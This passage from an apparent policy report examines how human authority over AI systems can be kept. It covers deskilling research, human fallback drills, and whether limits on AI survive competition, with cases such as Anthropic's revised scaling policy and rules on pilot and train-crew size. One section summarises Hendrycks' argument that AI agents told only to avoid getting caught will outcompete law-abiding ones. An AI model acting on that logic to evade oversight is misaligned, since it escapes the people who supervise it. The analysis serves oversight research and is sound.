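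Repeated votes also bring repeated lobbying. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) complains that reformers revived proposals on Section 702 that Congress had rejected only two years earlier. Reformers would answer that expiry dates are meant to reopen such questions. But a vendor with full-time lobbyists can more easily afford to lobby every year than a small civil liberties group can.

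Too many expiry dates would overwhelm the people who vote on renewals. If a city council had 40 AI systems on one-year terms, it would decide on a renewal about every nine days and would soon approve most of them without much thought. It would do better to reserve short terms for systems that replace trained staff or control essential services, and to check a random sample of the rest.

Limits on AI should not expire the way grants of authority do. In April 2025 a US executive order told agencies to put expiry dates on existing energy regulations, as Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) explains. Agencies can extend each date by up to five years at a time, after public comment on the costs and benefits. If a cap on an AI system's authority expired this way, a regulator that ran out of staff or time could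 let the cap lapse by missing the deadline.

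## How can people stay able to do the work themselves?

The right to take a job back from an AI system is of little use if nobody else can do the job. A board can withdraw a system's authority in an afternoon, but training people to replace the system may take years. The evidence that AI use weakens skill is stronger for people who are still learning than for experts. Rules to keep people in practice already exist, and aviation has the most complete set, but few require tests of whether a whole organisation could take over the work.

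### What people need in order to take over

Human fallback capacity has five parts, and an institution that lacks any one of them may be unable to do the work.

| Part | How it can fail | What an institution could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Practised skill | Staff remember the procedure but are slow and make mistakes | Speed and errors on cases done without AI |
| Enough staff | The skilled people can cover one shift but not three | People available within a day, against the number needed |
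| Current information | Staff don't know what the system has been doing | Whether they can describe the situation without asking the system |
| Working manual equipment | The vendor has removed the manual controls, or they have seized up | Share of equipment that staff have run by hand in the past year |
| Newly trained people | Experts retire and nobody succeeds them | People who qualify each year, against the number who leave |

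FirstEnergy's operators had the staff and authority to prevent the 2003 blackout but lacked current information. Ukraine's electricity distributors did better in December 2015, when hackers took over the control systems of three companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours by sending crews to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand. That worked because the breakers still had manual controls and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them.

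### Do experts lose skills they already have?

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "de-skilling" to mean the decline of a skill that someone once had. De-skilling is easier to notice than a failure to learn, because the person's current performance can be compared with their earlier performance. It is also simpler to remedy in principle, since the person can start practising again.

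The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes its design. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, doctors used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after.

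The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than AI may have caused the fall, however. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. He also doubted that people with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how many growths they find. Zhou adds that the average number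 of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed.

The patients also differed, but not every difference helps explain the result. Women made up 62% of the first group and 55% of the second. Doctors find more adenomas in men, so this difference should have raised detection in the second group.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the same journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply move their attention to other parts of the job when a tool takes over one part. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń's team replied to its critics that its study was meant to generate hypotheses and could not settle the question.

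A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after AI use were about the same.

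Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any effect may fade after doctors stop. But the Norwegian result for experienced doctors offers limited reassurance. Its margin of error includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so the trial could have missed a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also made no measurable difference to these doctors while they were using it, and they may never have relied on it.

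A third study, also not randomised, followed 53 doctors for three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. Sánchez (2026) reviews AI in diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?* and classes the Polish finding as a "signal", a label for results from a single study or from designs open to other explanations.

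The colonoscopy studies therefore give moderate reason to worry about experts' attention while they use AI regularly, but little evidence of lasting damage. The doctors in these studies also delegated only part of the work, since they still held the instrument and looked at every patient. An engineer whose AI system runs the grid may do no dispatching for years, and studies of a few months with a part-time assistant cannot show how much she would forget.

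### Do beginners learn the skill at all?

Experts can regain a skill they have stopped practising, but people who learned the job alongside AI may never have developed it. Randomised trials give firmer evidence of this danger.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

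The largest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them, which probably taught them how. Debugging is also the skill people most need to supervise code written by AI.

Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. These subgroups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would remember a year later.

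Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger experiments with a simpler skill. People solved fraction problems with or without AI for about ten minutes, then everyone did three more without it. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the practice phase, and AI could have helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. When they repeated the experiment with an ability test beforehand, the AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%. This smaller gap is more believable, and still notable after such brief AI use. Participants had no financial incentive to answer correctly, which may have made it easier to give up.

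In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% of those who had asked for hints. A study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), supports the idea that design matters. Unrestricted AI help improved students' practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. An AI tutor designed to guide them avoided most of this harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that it remains a challenge to help people who have used AI perform better unaided than people who never had it.

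Managers may not realize early on that workers are failing to build skills. In a puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's performance with AI overstated how well they did later on their own. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have and provide little evidence of whether new people are acquiring them. A company could therefore report rising output for years while fewer and fewer of its workers became experts.

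Tests without AI can reveal whether people use it to support their practice or to avoid practising. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Practising in a way that suggested heavy AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to teams for two major contests. The study suggests that contests that ban AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than avoid it. It cannot show that the contests caused better learning, but trainees who expect to be tested without AI have an obvious reason to learn.

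An institution that keeps its experts in practice can still run out of them. If the grid operator needs 60 engineers for manual dispatch and loses 20% of them a year, it has to qualify 12 new ones every year, and they need real work to learn on. Beginners learn on routine cases, which are usually the first that an institution gives to AI.

### Practice rules in aviation and at sea

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation", one of which is that automating a task takes away the practice operators will need when the machine fails. The standard example is Air France flight 447. In 2009 its airspeed sensors gave faulty readings over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft and crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. The accident report, quoted in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*,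 listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes.

Under the standard US rules, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. Pilots can meet this rule while the autopilot flies almost everything between take-off and landing. A captain must also pass a proficiency check at least once a year, usually in a simulator. Since 2019, airlines have had to train pilots to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and to recover from a full stall. Beyond these requirements, regulators mostly give advice. *An Intelligent Evaluation Algorithm for Pilot Flight Training Ability* describes a 2013 safety alert in which the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to improve pilots' manual flying.

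These checks measure how well each pilot performs set manoeuvres, and a pilot who fails cannot fly passengers until she passes. Most other fields have no such consequence. But the manoeuvres may not test the skills that fade first. In a 2014 experiment led by Stephen Casner of NASA, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Most could still control the aircraft well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position or working out what to do next. Flying has become much safer over the same decades, but better aircraft and navigation also contributed, so we can't tell from the accident record how much the practice rules achieve.

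The US Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was far more accurate. It resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. The first students received only about three hours of instruction. This helps instructors retain the knowledge and gives officers a basis for further training, but few people could navigate an ocean after three hours' teaching. The Navy does not appear to have published figures on how many officers can still navigate this way years later.

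The Navy has produced better evidence on ordinary ship-handling. In 2003 it replaced most of the classroom training for new ship's officers with self-study on compact discs. After two collisions killed 17 sailors in 2017, it tested 164 junior officers in simulators. All were already qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. Evaluators had no concerns about 27, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. Neither the training nor the tests involved AI, but the results show how much a formal qualification can overstate what people can do.

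### Rights to deal with a person

A legal right to a human alternative can indirectly keep people in practice, because an institution has to employ someone to handle the requests. Under the GDPR, people can demand human intervention and contest the result when a company makes a fully automated decision about them on the basis of a contract or their explicit consent. In 2022 France's highest administrative court ruled that the state could not require people to apply for residence permits online unless it offered another route to those who could not manage it. The case concerned web forms, but the same reasoning could apply to an AI caseworker.

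Neither right includes a way to measure whether it works. The GDPR sets no target for how many people must be available or how skilled they should be. In France, the national rights ombudsman still reported widespread problems with online residence permits in late 2024.

A right to ask for a person preserves only a little capacity, even when it works well. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency with 2,000 decisions a day needs half an hour to make each one without AI. If 5% of claimants ask for a person, the agency needs about eight caseworkers who each work six hours a day. It would need about 167 to make all the decisions without AI.

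### What a full rule would contain

The agency would first decide how much work it must be able to do in an emergency. If a third of its cases are urgent, it needs about 56 caseworkers to decide them by hand. That number would be its minimum staffing level, and only people who had decided cases unaided in the past three months would count toward it.

To keep 56 people in practice, the rule could require each person to decide ten cases a week without AI. This would take five hours of each person's week and cover 5.6% of the agency's work. The agency should pick these cases at random, because staff would probably pick easy ones. Random selection also allows a fair comparison between work with and without AI, which the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. Detecting a fall as large as the one in that study takes roughly 800 cases in each period. The agency would reach that number in under two weeks,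 but a single doctor might need years, so hospitals would have to combine results across a department.

Some people would get a worse service as a result. Sánchez cites a trial in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and patients might reasonably object to losing that benefit so that a doctor can practise. To avoid this, the caseworker or doctor can decide first and then see the AI's answer. The institution can record the unaided decision and still use the better one. Where there is no time to decide twice, staff can practise on simulators instead.

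Somebody also has to check that people are really working without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and a third of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after a warning. Shen and Tamkin solved this by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens. Caseworkers under pressure to clear a queue would be at least as tempted to use AI.

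Individual practice does not test whether the organisation can take over, so the rule would also need timed handover drills. Several times a year, the agency would switch off the AI system, at first on an announced date and later without warning. It would record how long staff took to find the open cases and to decide the first urgent one, and how many mistakes they made. The drill should use whoever is on duty, because results from hand-picked veterans would reveal little about how the usual staff would manage.

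Finally, the agency would publish the results. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately and to schedule periods of "AI-off practice". Publication makes it harder to cut the training budget quietly, though details that could help an attacker might go only to a regulator. Failing a drill also needs to have consequences, and the simplest would be that the agency cannot give its AI system any new work until it passes.

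Nobody has tested this combination as a whole. Aviation provides evidence that regulators can enforce regular individual checks for decades, but airlines pay a lot for the simulators pilots practise on, and a public agency with a tight budget would look for exemptions.

### Is it wasteful to keep obsolete skills?

People have given up many skills to machines without much harm. Few engineers can use a slide rule, and they don't need to learn. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews the colonoscopy dispute, says there is only thin field evidence that using AI makes people less capable when they work without it, and that research on earlier technologies suggests the opposite.

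A skill is worth preserving when the work cannot stop, no independent substitute exists, and relearning the skill would take longer than people could manage without it. Engineers can safely forget how to use slide rules because anyone whose calculator breaks can buy another from a different maker. A shop can pause refunds for a week if its AI refund system fails, but a grid operator has to keep the power on. A substitute such as an older conventional program is sometimes cheaper than keeping people trained, but it only helps if it would not fail for the same reason as the AI system.

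For essential services, keeping people able to do the work can cost little compared with the risk. If 60 engineers cost $150,000 each, keeping them costs $9 million a year. If their being unable to take over would lead to a $5 billion blackout, they are worth the money as long as the chance of needing them is above about one in 550 each year. They also do useful work in the meantime by checking the system's plans. This argument supports keeping a limited number of people practised, but not making everyone do the work by hand.

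### What if no person could do the work?

Regular practice can help people keep their skills, but it won't prepare them to take over work they could never do as well as AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends regular work without AI, just as pilots practice flying without autopilot. It also reports that human experts score about 65% on a test of doctoral-level science questions, while the best AI model's score rose from 39% in 2023 to roughly 94% in 2026. Practice might keep an expert at 65%, but if an institution comes to depend on the AI's higher accuracy, practice will not enable its staff to match it.

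Often the human fallback only has to be tolerable. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI scored 74% on difficult diagnoses, and the AI model alone scored 92%. A hospital that lost the model would make more mistakes, but it could stay open. To do so, it needs to preserve the older way of working, including enough staff to work that way. If AI let the hospital treat three times as many patients with the same doctors, going back would leave two-thirds of the patients untreated, even if every doctor had kept her skills.

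People can't do some work at all, even slowly. The F-16 fighter is aerodynamically unstable, and no pilot could keep it in the air without the flight computer's constant corrections. Manual practice would have been useless, so its designers relied on four parallel computer channels and an ejection seat. An AI system might coordinate two million home batteries to balance a grid from second to second. Engineers could not take over, but each battery could go back to a simple timetable, at a higher cost and with less spare power. The useful drill would be to run the batteries on the timetable for a week each year and check whether the grid stays stable.

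The objection therefore rules out drills for some kinds of work, but not other fallbacks, such as using a simpler program, shutting down safely or doing without the service for a while. These also fail if people have built so much around the AI system that they cannot manage with anything less. If an institution can foresee this, it should treat the original grant of power as irreversible and leave that decision to people, even if the system's first tasks are small.

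## Can a limit survive when rivals delegate more?

Trained staff, slower decisions and smaller transactions all cost money, and a competitor that avoids them can charge less. But some limits on automation have survived strong competition for decades, mostly where one regulator binds every competitor and can easily see who complies. Voluntary limits are easier to abandon, and limits between states have the least support.

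### The argument that competition dissolves limits

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a mathematical model of a race to build a transformative AI system, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety makes a team more likely to avoid disaster if it wins, but it also slows the team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

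Suppose the leading team's capability is 0.3 higher than its only rival's, and both teams know this. If the rival takes no precautions, the leader can choose a safety level of just under 0.3 and still win, which leaves about a 70% chance of disaster. This assumes that each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. If each team instead values the other's safe victory at half the value of its own, the leader can raise its safety to almost 0.6 before the rival would gain by undercutting it. So the danger depends heavily on how much the rivals hate losing to each other. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities.

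The model is about building AI, but firms that use AI face a similar choice. A bank whose staff check an AI system's lending decisions will answer customers more slowly than one that lets the system decide alone.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone calculates so carefully. He expects people to check AI outputs closely at first, then to drop the checks for efficiency after months or years without an error. He also expects companies to give their systems vaguer tasks and, to carry them out, access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. He predicts that companies and countries that resist will lose ground to those that don't.

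Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to do better and more firms will copy it. By the same reasoning, firms that limit their AI systems loosely will tend to do better than firms that limit them tightly.

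How fast selection removes a limit depends on how much the limit slows growth. If firms without the limit start with 10% of a market and grow by 15% a year while the others grow by 5%, they will have half the market after about 24 years, even if no firm changes its policy. If the limit slows growth by only one percentage point, this will take about 230 years. The shift would probably be faster in both cases, because firms copy successful rivals.

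Hendrycks calls his account of the future speculative and accepts that economic and global coordination could stop the process, though it would have to be unprecedented. Selection favours whatever the environment rewards, so if a regulator revokes the licence of any firm that drops a limit, the firms that keep it will spread. His argument is strongest where nobody can set rules for all the competitors.

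### Repeal, exemption and compliance in name only

Suppose a law requires insurers to have a person decide every claim above $10,000. Insurers that want to automate these decisions could persuade the legislature to repeal the law. They could also ask for exemptions, perhaps for small insurers, urgent claims or trial schemes, until the law covers very few claims. Or they could comply in name only, by giving an employee 500 claims a day to sign.

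Open repeal is the easiest of these to resist because everyone can see it. Exemptions attract less attention, and some are sensible, so opponents have to argue against each one separately. Organizations can comply in name only without permission and without intending to evade the law, as at the software company where human review shrank while output tripled. A limit that is still in force on paper may therefore have already stopped working, and rivals who suspect this have a reason to stop complying too.

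### A game between two firms

Two competing firms each decide whether to keep a limit on what their AI systems may do. The numbers in the table stand for profits.

| | Firm B keeps the limit | Firm B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the limit** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 5, B gets 13 |
| **Firm A drops the limit** | A gets 13, B gets 5 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

If firm B keeps the limit, firm A gets 13 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops the limit, A gets 8 by dropping it and 5 by keeping it. Dropping the limit earns A an extra 3 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms drop the limit and get 8 each, although each would get 10 if both kept it.

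A regulator can change the result by fining firms that drop the limit. Keeping the limit becomes each firm's best choice once the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds 3. If the regulator catches one violation in five, the fine must exceed 15, but if it catches three in five, the fine only needs to exceed 5. A firm can't pay more than it has, so if the most it can lose is 12, no fine will deter it unless the regulator catches more than a quarter of violations. Compliance in name only is a serious threat because it lowers the chance of detection.

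The game leaves out several things that can keep a limit in place without a regulator. One is that firms usually compete for many years. Suppose each firm keeps the limit only as long as the other does. A firm that drops the limit gains 3 in the first year but loses 2 in every later year, because both firms then earn 8 instead of 10. Dropping it pays only if the firm values each year's profit at less than 60% of the previous year's, and few firms are that impatient. But if the rival takes five years to notice, the threshold rises to about 90%, and many firms would then gain by dropping the limit.

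Repeated dealings also don't protect a limit if one victory ends the competition. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which safe developers bear an extra cost and move more slowly. When the race is short, developers who ignore safety tend to win. A firm has little reason to worry about retaliation if it believes the first company to automate its industry will dominate permanently.

The risk of accidents may also deter a firm from dropping its limit. Suppose dropping it brings a 10% chance each year of an accident that does 40 worth of damage. The expected damage is 4 a year, so a firm that bears all of it will keep the limit even without a regulator. If customers and neighbours bear three-quarters of the damage, the firm's expected loss is only 1, and it will drop the limit. Liability law can make the firm pay for the rest. In *To regulate or not*, the risk falls only on developers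 who skip safety, whereas in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors a disaster ruins everyone, including careful teams.

Reputation has a similar effect if customers can tell which firms keep the limit and care enough to switch suppliers. It can also hurt those firms, because customers may prefer faster and cheaper service from rivals that delegate more.

### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

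Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under earlier versions, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. Most of the policy concerns how Anthropic builds and secures its models, but one threshold concerns the power people give to AI systems. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access to sensitive assets to commit sabotage with lasting consequences.

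Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem much like the two-firm game. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high.
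- Governments had acted slowly, in a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth.
- No company could meet some of the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

The new policy replaces the promise with commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, it will match those measures, delaying development if necessary. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still includes an appendix of commitments related to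 competitors.

This resembles the strategy of keeping a limit only as long as the other firm does, which works well in repeated games. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it is ahead and whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough. A single careless competitor also releases it from the duty to match the others.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word. Some of them concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. He also reports a worry that other companies will see no reason to make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Anthropic's critics valued the old promise because it did not depend on what competitors did.

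Anthropic's argument reasonably describes its incentives. In the game, a firm that keeps the limit when its rival does not gets 5, and the rival gets 13. But the company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before competition had made it too hard to keep.

GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, which Anthropic says it had been able to adopt alone at reasonable cost. It dropped the promise that could have made it fall behind the leading developers. A voluntary limit can be useful if it lasts long enough for legislators to copy it, and the first version of Anthropic's policy may have influenced both legislators and other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU have since begun to require developers to publish plans for managing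 catastrophic risks.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended access to other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator are both to check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure any problems get fixed.

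The accord is one page long, and the president called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, although the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

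A voluntary accord adds no fine to the two-firm game. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House. The accord may survive anyway because it places little burden on these companies and does not stop them from giving any particular decision to an AI system. The greater danger is that companies comply in name only. If each company chooses its own auditor and testing method, it can pick a lenient auditor and still keep its promise, and its competitors may be unable to tell. Publishing audit results or using a common auditor would reduce this problem. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so the accord's effect is still unknown.

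### Two pilots in the cockpit

Airlines compete hard on cost, and pilots are expensive. US rules require at least two on an airliner, and long flights now often carry three or four. Airbus and others have studied ways to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, so that long flights could operate with two. Using a single pilot for the whole flight would save even more.

In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the results of a study of both ideas. It concluded that, with current cockpit technology, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot at the controls would be as safe as two. The problems included fatigue, sudden illness in a pilot flying alone, the loss of cross-checking, and the time a sleeping pilot needs to become fully alert. EASA did not permanently rule out smaller crews. It planned to study next how better cockpit technology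 could help two pilots.

Pilots' unions on both sides of the Atlantic had campaigned against the change. In 2018 the US Congress dropped a proposed research programme on single-pilot cargo planes after pilots objected. In 2015, after a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people aboard, EASA recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times. It relaxed that advice the following year, so even a terrible accident may keep a precaution in place only briefly.

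Crew requirements have also been relaxed before, though the rule is strong today. Many large jets once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Unions fought to keep the third crew member, but in 1981 a US presidential task force found that two people could safely fly the new generation of airliners, and airlines phased the job out. Flying continued to get safer, so it was probably right to drop this limit.

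### Two people on a freight train

US railroads have also wanted to run trains with one-person crews. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, required at least two crew members unless a one-person crew would be at least as safe. In August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the rule two to one.

In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The FRA responded the next month by ordering a review of crew sizes, according to the court's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw. Pressure grew after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023.

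The memory of an accident can help keep a limit in place even if the limit is a bad one, and neither of these accidents proves that two-person crews are safer than one-person crews. The Lac-Mégantic train was parked and unattended when it rolled away, and Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the disaster. The East Palestine train had three people aboard. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person crews have operated safely and that no substantial data support the rule. Reuters' *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté* reports that the dissenting judge also found the evidence inadequate and said the FRA had ignored the labour costs.

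The rule survived these arguments partly because of how Congress had written the law. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Railroad Safety Act does not require the FRA to find that a rule is "appropriate", a word that required regulators to consider costs in an earlier air pollution case. The court also gave less weight to the predicted labour costs because the FRA might grant special approval for one-person crews. The limit could disappear if the FRA grants these approvals freely.

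The politics of crew size have changed more than once. The FRA had earlier withdrawn a proposal on crew size, and another appeals court ruled against that withdrawal (FreightWaves, *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*). The union SMART-TD (2025), which represents many train crews, argued in court alongside the regulator. The train drivers' union BLET later praised the Trump administration for defending a rule that the Biden administration had issued. The dispute may not be over, because in September the railroads asked the full court to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*).

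### Which conditions keep a limit in place?

The game and the cases suggest six conditions that help a limit survive. The table also includes the brokers' trading caps described earlier.

| | Two pilots | Two train crew | Brokers' trading caps | Anthropic's pause promise | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Visible compliance | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Little so far |
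| Low cost | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Firm pays for the harm | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Organised defenders | Yes | Yes | Few | Few | Few |
| Remembered accident | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Held | Held so far | Held | Repealed | Too early to tell |

All three cases where the limit held had a shared regulator. The game explains why, since a shared regulator removes the advantage a firm would gain by dropping the limit while its rivals kept it. If every airline must pay for two pilots, none loses customers to a competitor that pays for one. But a regulator may itself compete with regulators elsewhere, and a common rule can be delayed for everyone at once, as the EU's high-risk AI duties were.

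A limit seems able to survive if it is inexpensive to keep or has organised defenders. Trading caps have few passionate defenders but hardly need them, since a firm saves little by removing its cap. Two-person crews are expensive, but unions have fought for them for years. Many limits on AI would be expensive to keep and have no comparable defenders. At a benefits agency, for example, claimants rarely know one another, and caseworkers lose influence as their numbers fall. A rule that preserves trained staff therefore has a political advantage over one that only requires a signature, because the staff have a reason to defend it. But staff who want to keep their jobs can also end up defending rules that no longer help anyone.

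Limits on AI are easier to enforce when outsiders can count or test what they require, such as the number of staff who can do the work unaided or the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. An inspector can count the people in a cockpit in seconds, but would need much longer to find out whether a manager had really considered 50 dismissals that an AI system recommended.

Liability is weakest for the largest disasters. The damage from the Lac-Mégantic accident far exceeded what the railway could pay. It had only C$25 million of liability insurance and filed for bankruptcy about a month after the accident. A company that expects either a $1 billion or a $10 billion disaster to bankrupt it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller one. Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would charge more to firms that took greater risks. But if power granted to AI led to a catastrophe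 that disabled a whole economy, no insurer could cover it.

The need for a remembered accident is even harder to meet, because dependence on an AI system can grow without any accident happening. Failed handover drills could partly substitute for accidents if institutions published the results. A report that a hospital had to stop treating patients after four hours without its AI system would at least give campaigners and legislators a specific case to cite.

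Five cases are too few to establish which conditions matter most, and limits that survived are easier to notice than those that disappeared quietly. Nor do the conditions guarantee that a limit will survive. The flight engineer's job had a shared regulator, visible compliance and a determined union, but it disappeared once a credible body decided that two people were enough.

Under both crew rules, whoever wants a smaller crew has to show that it would be as safe, a feature the six conditions leave out. This greatly helps a limit survive when the evidence is uncertain, as it will often be for new AI systems. If the regulator had instead had to prove that the larger crew was safer, the two rules might not have survived.

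### Why limits are weaker between states

No international body can fine a major power for giving too much authority to its AI systems. It is also hard to verify compliance, such as whether a drone chooses its own targets. In the two-firm game, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 3. Between states, both are often close to zero, so the lack of a shared regulator and the difficulty of verifying compliance are the two most serious weaknesses.

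The other conditions help only a little. States rarely pay for the harm they do to foreigners. Unions and campaigners can press their own government but have little influence over its rival. In a war, an army slowed by a limit may lose lives or a battle, which helps explain why US targeting doctrine leaves room for complete autonomy and why the Geneva talks have produced no treaty. The memory of an accident can affect policy in other countries, as when a disaster in Quebec led to a review of train crews in the United States. But governments hide many military accidents, so other countries may never hear of them.

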